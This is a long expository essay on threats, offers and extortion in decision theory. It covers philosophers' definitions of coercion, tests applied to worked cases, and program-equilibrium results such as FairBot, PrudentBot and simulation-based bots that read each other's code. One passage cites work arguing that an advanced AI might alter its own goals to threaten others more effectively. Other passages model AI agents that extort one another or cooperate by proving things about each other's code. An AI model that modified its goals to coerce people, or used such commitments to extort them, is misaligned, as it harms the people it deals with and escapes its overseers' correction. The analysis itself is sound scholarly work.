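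For an updateless agent, the most natural definition of a threat is probably any proposal she benefits from being known to refuse. But this would make half of the 2010 claim empty, because an agent who chooses the best policy would refuse threats by definition. She would also have to work out the best policy before she could tell whether a proposal is a threat, so the label couldn't help her choose. To be substantive, the claim needs a test for threats that doesn't depend on already knowing the best policy.

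### What philosophers of coercion compare with

Economists and philosophers were working on this problem long before LessWrong existed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling defined a threat as a commitment to do something that the threatener would rather not do if the occasion arose. If he would want to do it anyway, he is only giving a warning. Schelling also observed that a person bears the burden of a threat when it fails and of a promise when it succeeds. A kidnapper needs both a threat and a promise, because parents won't pay unless they believe that he will kill the child if they refuse and release the child if they pay.

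In "Coercion" (1969), Nozick compared a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes things worse than that for the recipient, and an offer if it makes them better. But "expected" can mean either what we predict or what we think people owe each other. Nozick imagined a master who beats his slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the master ought to behave. Nozick suggested that when the two comparisons give different results, we should use the course of events the recipient would prefer, which makes the master's proposal a threat.

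Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), relied more fully on morality, arguing that whether a proposal is a threat depends on what the person making it has a right to do. In an example from Nesov's discussion, a man sees a child drowning in a pond and won't pull her out unless someone pays him $1,000. If the default is that strangers do nothing, he is selling a service at a high price, but if he has a duty to save her, he is threatening to let her die.

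This approach suits courts, which must decide whether an agreement made under pressure is binding. It is less useful for the 2010 claim, because two agents with unrelated values may not recognise the same rights, and refusal would not prevent every wrongful demand. A man who truly doesn't care whether the child lives won't save her for free just because her parents have a policy of refusing to pay.

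### Three tests on five cases

There are at least three tests that don't appeal to rights.

Under the *ignoring test*, an action isn't a threat if the other party would take it even if he were certain that you would ignore him.

The *absence test* is whether you are worse off than if he didn't exist. Nozick used a version of it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argued that a blackmailer's silence is not a productive service, because his victims would be just as well off if he had never existed. Some people ask instead whether you are worse off than if he couldn't model you as someone who responds to incentives. This variant usually gives the same result as the ignoring test. A critic in Nesov's discussion objected that an agent who responds to no incentives isn't well defined, since it's unclear, for example, whether she would act at random.

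The *cost test*, which is close to Schelling's definition, asks whether the act costs him something and has no purpose except to influence you.

The examples here are a kidnapper, the baker, Carl with his wardrobe, a union on strike, and a factory that dumps dye into a river. The dye costs a laundry downstream $500 a week. Filtering it out would cost the factory $300 a week, and the owner offers to do it for $400 a week.

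| | Ignoring test | Absence test | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kidnapper** | threat | threat | threat |
| **Baker** | offer | offer | offer |
| **Carl** | threat | offer | threat |
| **Striking union** | threat | offer | threat |
| **Polluting factory** | offer | threat | offer |

The kidnapper is an easy case only if we consider his plan from the beginning. Once he has the child, he may want to kill her whether or not her parents pay, because she can identify him. If we applied the ignoring test only at that point, the ransom demand would count as an offer to spare her, which he would rather not do. But if he had been certain that her parents would never pay, he wouldn't have taken her. The test therefore has to cover the steps someone takes to get into a position to make a demand.

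The baker withholds bread from people who don't pay because bread costs her money to make, but Carl would rather give Dora the wardrobe than send it to the dump. Nineteenth-century railway companies fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that passengers would pay for second class, and some software companies disable features in the cheap version of a program. Many people resent these practices more than high prices. Their resentment makes sense by the ignoring test, because a company that knew nobody would pay more would have no reason to spoil the cheap version. But the company is making an offer by the absence test, because a third-class passenger is still better off than if there were no railway.

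The factory owner saves $300 a week by dumping the dye, so he would dump it even if the laundry ignored him. The laundry gains $100 a week if it pays him to stop, but if it refuses on principle, he keeps dumping. The absence test therefore seems to give the wrong advice. It would give better advice if the owner had built the factory upstream to collect the payments, or if he had since found a cleaner, less expensive process and kept the old one running only for the payments. The laundry might find it hard to tell whether he had done either.

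Nozick's view of a similar case would limit the price. He considered an author who has discovered something about a person that would help sell the author's book. Nozick thought the author could charge the person for leaving it out, but only as much as he expected to lose in royalties. By that rule, the factory owner could ask for $300 but not $400. At $300, he is no better off than if he had never dealt with the laundry, which gets the whole benefit of the bargain.

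The ignoring test and the cost test can give different answers when a threat is also meant to influence other people. Suppose a blackmailer holds compromising pictures of 50 people and publishes those of anyone who refuses, to frighten the rest. He would publish one victim's pictures even if he had known that she would ignore him, so he isn't threatening her by the ignoring test. He isn't threatening her by a strict reading of the cost test either, since influencing her isn't his only purpose. We could widen the cost test to include acts meant to influence anyone, and then he would be threatening her. But a state that jails thieves spends money on prisons largely to deter other thieves, so the law against theft would also become a threat that a TDT agent should ignore.

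A threat also has to come from someone who could have decided otherwise. *Extortion and Pascal's wager* suggests that we should respond to a god who offers heaven but ignore one who threatens hell. The post acknowledges that Pascal's wager usually treats the afterlife as a fact about the universe. If unbelievers go to hell the way people without umbrellas get wet in the rain, ignoring the warning deters no one.

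### Agents that adopt the reverse of your goals

Yudkowsky later singled out an extreme kind of threatener he called a "utility function inverter". According to the Alignment Forum's page *Roko's basilisk*, such an agent threatens that, if others don't comply, it will treat any outcome they value at *U* as worth −*U*, and so pursue whatever they most want to avoid. An AI that tortured people for not helping to create it would be one example. However, Yudkowsky was writing about agents who race to make commitments, not about Roko's argument.

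Yudkowsky argued that sane agents should oppose utility function inverters because nobody wants to live in a reality where negotiators commonly use this tactic. He guessed that children in dath ilan, a fictional society he invented, would learn a rule to destroy all inverters without inverting the inverters' own goals. Anyone who inverted an inverter's goals in response would become an inverter too.

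One sign of an inverter is that its choice of harm depends on what the victim dislikes. A company that builds a road through someone's garden because that is the shortest route would build it there even if the owner liked the idea. An inverter would build it there because the owner hated the idea, and would move the road if he liked it. The factory owner isn't an inverter either, since he would dump the dye even if the laundry could use it.

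This criterion has the advantage of not requiring a default, but it also covers some acts that people don't usually count as threats. A union, for example, strikes because the employer minds, and would pressure an employer who didn't mind in some other way. We could reserve the word "threat" for agents that seek the worst possible outcome for their victims. That would exclude a union that stops work but doesn't burn down the factory, but it would also exclude most blackmailers, including the restaurant critic, who only wants a free dinner. Yudkowsky's rule might help agents agree on what to outlaw, but the 2010 claim covers all blackmail.

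### Where the best test gives out

The ignoring test seems the best of these when applied to the whole plan. It gives sensible results for the kidnapper, the baker and the factory, and it identifies what a policy of refusal might prevent. It leaves three kinds of case undecided.

An FDT agent will pay a blackmailer who threatens everybody if enough other blackmailers do the same. Whether this contradicts the 2010 claim depends on how we word the test for a threat. The blackmailer would send the letter even if he were certain that this particular victim would ignore him, so by that test it isn't a threat and the claim stands. But he probably wouldn't bother if he were certain that nobody would ever pay, and by that test the letter is a threat and the claim is false.

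Another example is a strike. Suppose a worker produces $300 a day for her employer and could earn $100 a day elsewhere. Both do better with her in the job at any wage between those figures. She says she won't work for less than $250, and he says he won't pay more than $150. If she knew he would never pay more than $150, she would take it, since it beats $100. If he knew she would never accept less than $250, he would pay it, since he would still gain $50 a day. So each is threatening the other. If both follow a rule of ignoring threats, she doesn't work and they lose $200 a day between them. Someone in Nesov's discussion mentioned striking firefighters, where the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public, and both may be right.

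The absence test would classify both wage demands as offers, since each side is better off than if the other didn't exist, but it doesn't tell the two sides which demand to accept. Bargaining theorists face the same difficulty in choosing a "disagreement point", the outcome that follows if talks fail. The ignoring test even classifies a policy of refusing extortion as a threat. In the extortion game, a target who refuses risks losing 100 to avoid paying 10, which makes sense only if the extorter takes notice. An extorter who ignores threats could therefore justify ignoring the target's refusal. The absence test separates extortion from refusal, because the extorter can leave the target alone and be no worse off than if the target had never existed.

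The third case is an agent that changes what it wants. Someone who enjoys blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 not to blow up yours passes the ignoring test, because he would blow it up anyway. An extorter could therefore make his threats look like offers by coming to enjoy harming people. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might have reasons to alter its own goals to threaten others more effectively or to resist blackmail.

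In the extortion game, the change would be small. Harming the target lowers the extorter's payoff by 1, so he would prefer to do it if his enjoyment of it were worth slightly more than 1. The target's payoffs would stay the same, but the extorter would now have to give up that enjoyment to spare the target.

A target could ask whether the extorter would have changed his tastes if he had expected everyone to ignore him. If not, his new tastes are part of the extortion, and the demand is still a threat. But she would need to know his history, which he has reason to hide. She may be unable to distinguish him from someone who was always cruel and whom no policy of hers could have deterred.

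## What has been proved about agents that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied games in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. These players don't have to guess how a stranger thinks, whereas an agent that does may never find out whether the stranger is dangerous. Most of the theorems that bear on the 2010 claim are about games where the players can read each other's code.

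These results also address the regress that Yudkowsky couldn't stop in 2009, in which each agent will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. For example, if two programs each decide what to do by running the other, neither ever finishes.

### Matching texts

The oldest solution avoids reasoning about the opponent at all. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, arrived at the same program and built a general theory around it. In his model each player submits a program, a computer runs them all, and every program can treat the others as files to read and compare. His program for the prisoner's dilemma amounts to this:

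```
if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by being the only one to switch programs. Choosing this program doesn't require TDT. A CDT player who expected her opponent to submit it would submit it too, because her choice of program physically affects what the other program does.

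Tennenholtz assumed that the players share a programming language, and he left loops out of it so that every program would finish. The equilibrium depends on an exact comparison of the programs' text, so if one player adds a comment to her copy or writes the same rule in another language, the two programs defect against each other. Agents who have never been in contact have no reason to write the same text, so this equilibrium is of little use to acausal traders.

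### Löb's theorem and FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which are strong enough to describe what programs do. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

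FairBot cooperates with another FairBot, but this is much harder to see. Each program seems to be waiting for the other to move first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and every one of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that the two programs cooperate, in an unpublished draft that used a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

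By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the statement "if PA proves *p*, then *p* is true" only if PA can prove *p* itself. This restriction holds even though such statements seem harmless to prove, since we trust PA's proofs. Critch illustrates it with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the conjecture is false. If PA could prove "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then it is true", then PA would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a falsehood.

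The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that PA proves "if *p* is provable, then *p*", and let *s* be a sentence equivalent to "if *s* is provable, then *p*". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose that *s* is provable. Then "if *s* is provable, then *p*" is provable too. PA can check any finite proof, so "*s* is provable" is also provable. Together these give a proof of *p*.
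2. PA can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if *s* is provable, then *p* is provable".
3. Combining this with the initial assumption, PA proves "if *s* is provable, then *p*".
4. That sentence is equivalent to *s*, so PA has proved *s*.
5. PA can check this proof, so it proves "*s* is provable". With step 3, that gives *p*.

Let *p* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves *p*, FairBot's search will succeed and FairBot will cooperate, which makes *p* true. PA can therefore prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*" from FairBot's code alone. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *p*, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

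Two versions of FairBot can also cooperate when they aren't exact copies. Let *A* be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the code, PA proves that *B* holds if *A* is provable and that *A* holds if *B* is provable. PA therefore proves that "*A* and *B*" is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem again, PA proves "*A* and *B*". The two versions can be written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms.

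This avoids the regress because neither program has to trace the whole chain in which the first cooperates if the second does, which cooperates if the first does, and so on. Each needs only one finite proof, and Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists.

The result depends on which act requires a proof. Consider a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Against a copy of itself, the same argument applies with the two acts swapped, so both programs prove that they will defect, and they do. This program seems more generous than FairBot, but it does worse against its own copy than FairBot does. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the same swap to solve the open problem of what happens when the generous program meets a FairBot with the same limit on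 proof length. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so they must do opposite things. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the generous program cooperates.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. It therefore falls short of what Yudkowsky wanted in 2009, an agent that defects against anyone who cooperates unconditionally.

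Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against an agent that always cooperates with a joke about the common cold. A person with a cold would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus could mutate and make her ill enough to need a hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, and cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting her friends. Hardly anyone would think she is obliged to do that.

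Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove two things: that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot, and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. The programs then behave as follows:

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
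| **Text-matching program** | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

PrudentBot's second test needs stronger axioms than its first, so it runs in PA with the consistency of PA added as an axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that PA lacks this proof requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, derives this theorem from Löb's theorem by letting *p* be a contradiction. If PrudentBot ran both tests in plain PA, it couldn't cooperate even with itself.

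Programs of this kind need something like the reference to DefectBot, clumsy as it looks. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program's decision depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with such a program, so it cannot treat them differently.

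PrudentBot still doesn't quite test for what Yudkowsky had in mind. An opponent that defects against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperates with everything else would pass both tests. PrudentBot would then cooperate, although it could have defected without losing the opponent's cooperation. How the opponent treats DefectBot is only indirect evidence of how it would have treated a PrudentBot that defected.

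No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues describe a "TrollBot", which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against PrudentBot, which protects itself by defecting against DefectBot. They doubt that anyone would meet such a program in practice, but they found no satisfactory definition of "the best program" that leaves out opponents like TrollBot. Yudkowsky and Soares face the same difficulty when they restrict their claims for FDT to "fair" problems.

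### Programs with limited time

Barasz and colleagues analysed a version of FairBot that can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch limited each proof to *k* characters and asked whether two FairBots would still cooperate. If *k* is very small, neither can prove anything, and both defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two FairBots with the same limit cooperate whenever *k* is above some threshold.

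He extended this to any two programs that always cooperate when they find a short enough proof that the other will. The programs may have different code and different limits, provided that both limits are large enough and that each program searches further when its opponent's code is longer. Checking a proof within the proof system also must not take vastly more space than writing it down. The theorem establishes that a threshold for the limits exists but doesn't give its size, and Barasz and colleagues had warned that even the limited versions might need impractically long computations. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved again, in one specific proof system, that two limited FairBots cooperate, and verified the argument with the proof-checking software Lean.

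Critch also used the result to criticise CDT. No program can get 3 from FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate. But if two FairBots on separate computers print their answers at the same moment, the second one's answer has no causal effect on the first, so a CDT agent would say that the second should have printed "defect" and collected 3. Yudkowsky similarly objected to imagining an agent who takes both boxes and finds box B full, and in FairBot's case a theorem supports the objection.

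The programs in these theorems follow fixed rules and do not calculate expected utility. The theorems therefore show what a TDT agent might achieve by submitting such a program, but not whether an agent that decides by searching for proofs about the consequences of its own actions would do as well.

### Programs that run each other

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent whose code is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, but one can still run it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to stop two programs from running each other forever. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against his program, and makes the same move.

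When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating further, and every level above copies that answer, so both programs always cooperate. With ε at 5%, the chain averages 19 simulations.

A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 3 with probability 5% and 1 otherwise, or 1.1 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. In this game the equilibrium holds for any ε below one half. Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with a defector, so it averages 0.95 against DefectBot instead of 1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

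A simulating program and a FairBot can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) studies such mixed pairs. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates, it also proves that the simulating program cooperates, because that program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. FairBot then finds this proof and cooperates. So "FairBot cooperates" is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem again implies that it is provable.

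With three players, Oesterheld's method fails if each program simulates both of its opponents. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the total grows without limit. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everybody or take 8 for themselves, while player 1 can only move 3 from one of them to the other as a punishment. If player 1 simulates player 3 and sees her take the 8, he can't tell whether she did so unprovoked or to punish player 2 for doing it first.

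Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, with one or more numbers removed from the front of the list, so each simulated program gets a lower count and the process has to end. The program can look back over the history of simulated rounds and see who defected first. With a shared list, these programs can sustain nearly every outcome that text-matching programs can. Cooper and colleagues proved that without a shared list, programs that only simulate each other can't sustain all of these outcomes, and it is still unknown exactly which ones they can. Two agents who have never been in contact wouldn't obviously have such a list.

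### When the code is only partly visible

Acausal traders can't exchange source code, and at best they have a rough idea of each other's. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, which can range from perfect information to none. One of their programs applies FairBot's test to every possible opponent and cooperates if those that pass have a high enough total probability. This program can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one that fails the test.

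They also proved that if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, programs can sustain only the outcomes that were already equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, if Ben can only test Anna's program on some sample cases, she can submit one that behaves well on those cases but keeps the piano in the actual game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more visibility led to more cooperation.

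This seriously limits how useful the theorems are to agents in Armstrong's separate rooms. A prediction supports trade only if it would have been different had the other agent planned to defect.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz's main result covers all finite games. It uses a player's threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she responds as well as she can to what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma each player's threat point is 1, because a player who faces defection can still get 1 by defecting.

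Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that

- the players could get by some combination of strategies, allowing each to randomise independently
- give every player at least her threat point

To sustain a given outcome, all the players submit the same program, which compares the submitted texts. If they all match, each player's program plays that player's part in the outcome. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold her to her threat point, so she can't gain by deviating.

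Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after an older result about games that the same people play many times. In that result, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) recounts, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible payoffs that meet the same kind of minimum. Programs can do this in a single round because they read each other's code instead of observing past moves. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) drops Tennenholtz's ban on loops and lets the payoffs shrink as the programs take longer to run.

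The folk theorem considers only one deviator at a time, and this limit matters in another problem on Yudkowsky's 2009 list. Ten people divide a pie by majority vote. If six agree to share it and leave the other four with nothing, two of the six can offer the four a better deal, and two members of the new majority can then do the same. Yudkowsky, who got the problem from the economist Robin Hanson, could find no division that was safe from this. By the folk theorem, every division is an equilibrium, even one that gives a single person the whole pie, because the other nine can vote to give a lone deviator nothing. The theorem does not rule out six people changing their programs together.

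### Two equilibria in the extortion game

In the extortion game, the target either pays 10 or refuses, and the extorter either spares her or harms her. Harming her lowers her payoff by 100 and his by 1. If she refuses, he does best by sparing her and getting 0, so his threat point is 0. If he harms her, she does best by refusing and losing 100, so her threat point is −100. Any outcome that gives him at least 0 and her at least −100 is therefore a program equilibrium.

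"No threat, no payment" qualifies, with payoffs of 0 and 0. Tennenholtz's recipe gives this program, which both players submit:

```
if playing as the extorter:
    if the target's program is identical to this one: spare
    otherwise: harm
if playing as the target:
    refuse
```

Payment also qualifies, with 10 for the extorter and −10 for the target. The program differs only in the target's part:

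```
if playing as the extorter:
    if the target's program is identical to this one: spare
    otherwise: harm
if playing as the target:
    if the extorter's program is identical to this one: pay
    otherwise: refuse
```

A target who submits anything other than the second program suffers the harm and loses at least 100, so she is better off submitting it and losing 10. An extorter who submits anything else is refused and gets at most 0, so he is better off submitting it and gaining 10.

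There are many more equilibria. If the target pays with probability *q* and the extorter harms her with probability *h*, he gets 10*q* − *h* on average and she gets −10*q* − 100*h*.

| Target pays | Extorter harms | Extorter's payoff | Target's payoff | Program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | 0 | 0 | yes |
| half the time | never | 5 | −5 | yes |
| always | never | 10 | −10 | yes |
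| always | 90% of the time | 9.1 | −100 | yes |
| always | always | 9 | −110 | no, she can get −100 by refusing |
| never | always | −1 | −100 | no, he can get 0 by sparing her |

In the fourth row the target pays every time, and the extorter still harms her nine times out of ten. He gains nothing from the harm, but the agreed text prescribes it, and the target's program would stop paying if he submitted a different text. It is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to such a text, yet the outcome is an equilibrium, which shows how little being an equilibrium means here.

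So the equilibrium that Yudkowsky called obvious exists in this model, even when the programs can't read each other's code. In that ordinary game, an extorter who always spares and a target who always refuses are in equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium, because harming lowers the extorter's payoff by 1 and paying lowers the target's by 10, whatever the other player does. The equilibrium in which the target pays appears only when the programs can read each other's code. Reading code lets two players escape mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also lets an extorter make a threat that the target has reason to believe.

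This is clearer with proof-based programs, because their texts don't need to match. Suppose the extorter's program spares the target if it can prove that she will pay, and otherwise harms her. Her program pays if it can prove that he will spare her, and otherwise refuses. This is the same loop that makes two FairBots cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so by Löb's theorem both proofs exist, and she pays and is spared. Neither player can do better by switching programs.

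The model also has an equilibrium in which the players make a beneficial trade and ignore the extortion. If the extorter and the target play the prisoner's dilemma and the extortion game at the same time, and their payoffs are added up, the threat points are 1 for the extorter and −99 for the target. Cooperating without paying gives them 2 each, which is more than either threat point. Such an equilibrium exists in any finite game where the default outcome is an ordinary equilibrium, because an ordinary equilibrium never gives a player less than their threat point, and the trades leave everybody at least as well off as the default. This provides part of the existence proof that the 2010 claim needs, at least where the players and their options are fixed in advance and the default is clear. But cooperating *and* paying is also an equilibrium, because it gives the extorter 12 and the target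 −8, and both are above their threat points.

Barasz and colleagues noticed that in games more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma, programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a bargaining problem and no way to resolve it. In the extortion case, the extorter would like to submit his half of the payment program, and the target would like to submit a program that always refuses. Each choice belongs to a different equilibrium. If both players submit the programs they prefer, he harms her, she loses 100, and he loses 1.

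## Which agent commits first

The argument for refusing threats assumes that a threatener first works out whether her victim will pay and then acts on the answer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) builds this assumption into an example. A researcher has a computer virus that, once released, would cost her and an AI trading agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She can predict the agent perfectly and will release the virus only if she is quite sure of being paid, so she does not threaten an agent that would refuse.

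Suppose the researcher also follows a timeless theory. She may reason that the agent refuses only because refusal deters her, and that she would do better not to be deterred. If she would release the virus whatever she predicted the agent would do, an agent that knew this would save $50 million by paying.

### Mirror-image policies

A smaller example makes the conflict easier to see. One agent owns a cookie that is worth 1 to whoever ends up with it. The other can send a letter saying that he will blow them both up unless he gets the cookie, and an explosion would cost each of them 100. Before they meet, each settles on a policy. The writer's payoff comes first:

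| | Owner gives in to letters | Owner refuses whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer never sends a letter** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Writer sends one whatever happens** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

The writer does best not to send his letter if the owner is committed to refusing, but the owner does best to hand over the cookie if the writer is committed to sending it. Her refusal is itself a kind of threat, because if he sends the letter anyway, they both get blown up. Any reason she has to commit to refusing looks like a reason for him to commit to sending. If both commit, they lose 100 each.

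A symmetry argument, like the one used for the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, shows that a TDT agent can't assume refusing is safe, but it doesn't prove that she gives in. The argument is that if TDT told the owner to refuse no matter what, it would also tell the writer to send no matter what, and since that ends in an explosion, TDT can't tell the owner to refuse. This would be a proof only if the two players were in exactly the same position, as twins are. Here one player has the cookie and the other doesn't, so their choices need not match.

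The order of events doesn't settle who commits first either. The letter comes before the reply, but each agent may have chosen a policy by predicting the other's. The outcome depends on which of them takes the other's policy as fixed, since the writer sends nothing if he does and the owner loses her cookie if she does.

In August 2009, while discussing TDT on LessWrong, Yudkowsky listed "who acts first" in timeless negotiations as an open problem. Dai suggested that the order might depend on which agent can simulate the other. If Anna can simulate Ben but he can't simulate her, then Ben in effect moves first, because Anna has to take his choice as given. Yudkowsky thought that probably neither agent would move first, since both would want to, but he couldn't say what would happen instead.

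In the same exchange he stated an early version of the 2010 claim. He wrote that an agent should decide in advance to accept advantageous offers but to defy an opponent who has bound itself to destroy the universe unless it gets a ransom. He wanted the agent to refuse even if the opponent ignores the defiance, which leads to the worst cell of the table. He also said that his understanding was shaky and that he wouldn't dare try any of this in real life.

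### The baron and the countess

By March 2010, a few months before the claim, Yudkowsky had presented a model of blackmail at a workshop, and Armstrong had written it up as *The Blackmail Equation*. A baron who has had an affair with a countess threatens to reveal it unless she pays him 10. The scandal would cost each of them 100. The baron's payoff comes first:

| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
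|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron stays silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

This is the extortion game again, except that carrying out the threat costs the baron 100 instead of 1. The countess can only pay or not pay, but the baron chooses a tactic, meaning a response to each of her two options. For each tactic, he asks what she would do if she knew that he had adopted it:

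| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anti-blackmail** | reveal | stay silent | don't pay | 0, 0 |
| **Blabbermouth** | reveal | reveal | don't pay | −100, −100 |
| **Not-a-word** | stay silent | stay silent | don't pay | 0, 0 |
| **Blackmail** | stay silent | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |

The blackmailer adopts the blackmail tactic and the victim pays. Because he never has to carry out the threat, his calculation comes out the same however much carrying it out would hurt him, even if he also promised to burn down his own palace.

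Armstrong lists several conditions for the baron's threat to work if he and the countess are AIs that follow timeless theories. They must exchange source code and both be rational. The baron must be able to choose a tactic that depends on what the countess does, while she can choose only whether to pay. She must also treat his choice as a fixed fact that she can't influence, and his model of her must include this. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem is in the same position, because the agent has to accept the predictor's rule for filling the box and then choose. Accepting the other party's choice as fixed wins the agent a million dollars in Newcomb's problem but makes the countess lose 10.

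The baron's blackmail works mainly because the countess treats his choice as fixed. In Armstrong's sketch of the two programs, the baron runs the countess's program on each tactic in turn and picks the one that pays him best. His choice therefore depends on what her program returns. If it returned "don't pay" on the input "blackmail", he would expect that tactic to cost him 100 and would pick one of the harmless ones instead. An FDT agent in her place would take this dependence into account and refuse. To get money out of such an agent, the baron would have to commit to blackmail without first checking how her program responds. But if he did that and she refused anyway, they would lose 100 each.

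Armstrong argues that two agents can't have this advantage over each other, since each would have to believe correctly that the other takes their choice as fixed. In a footnote, he calls the argument as presented "a lie", because the accurate version would be tedious, and grants that the two programs might run forever against other opponents. But a third party can have the advantage over the baron. The countess's brother, an archduke, can protect her by promising to shoot the baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair, provided the baron takes the archduke's choices as fixed. The model shows what follows once someone has the advantage, but not who would get it.

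Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* asked why the countess couldn't have committed never to respond to blackmail. One answer was that whoever commits first wins, so a vow she makes after the baron has bound himself is worthless. Another reader thought the word "first" made no sense here, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do, so it can only reveal a commitment it already has.

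The reader who raised the question proposed that she pay only blackmailers who would threaten her regardless, and refuse even those if someone had deliberately made them that way to profit from the exception. This rule handles blackmailers who are stubborn by nature, but she would still have to refuse a baron who has deliberately bound himself, which he may already have done.

### How computing more can earn less

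If Dai was right that the agent who can simulate the other moves second, then the less capable agent may have the advantage in a contest of threats. Greater capability is also a disadvantage in "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem described by Gary Drescher. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions, rather than a simulation of it. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. It works out what she has predicted, no longer sees the prediction as depending on its choice, and takes both boxes. She can foresee this without simulating the agent, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

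The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives a formal version. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, using proofs up to a certain length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. These are stronger than PA, the axioms that FairBot uses, and can prove that PA is consistent. The agent searches through all the proofs in PA. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The reasoning then goes as follows:

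1. Suppose that box B is full. The predictor's search was finite, so PA can retrace it and prove that the box is full. The agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and it takes both.
2. Suppose that box B is empty. PA can prove this too, and the best result the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both boxes. It takes both.
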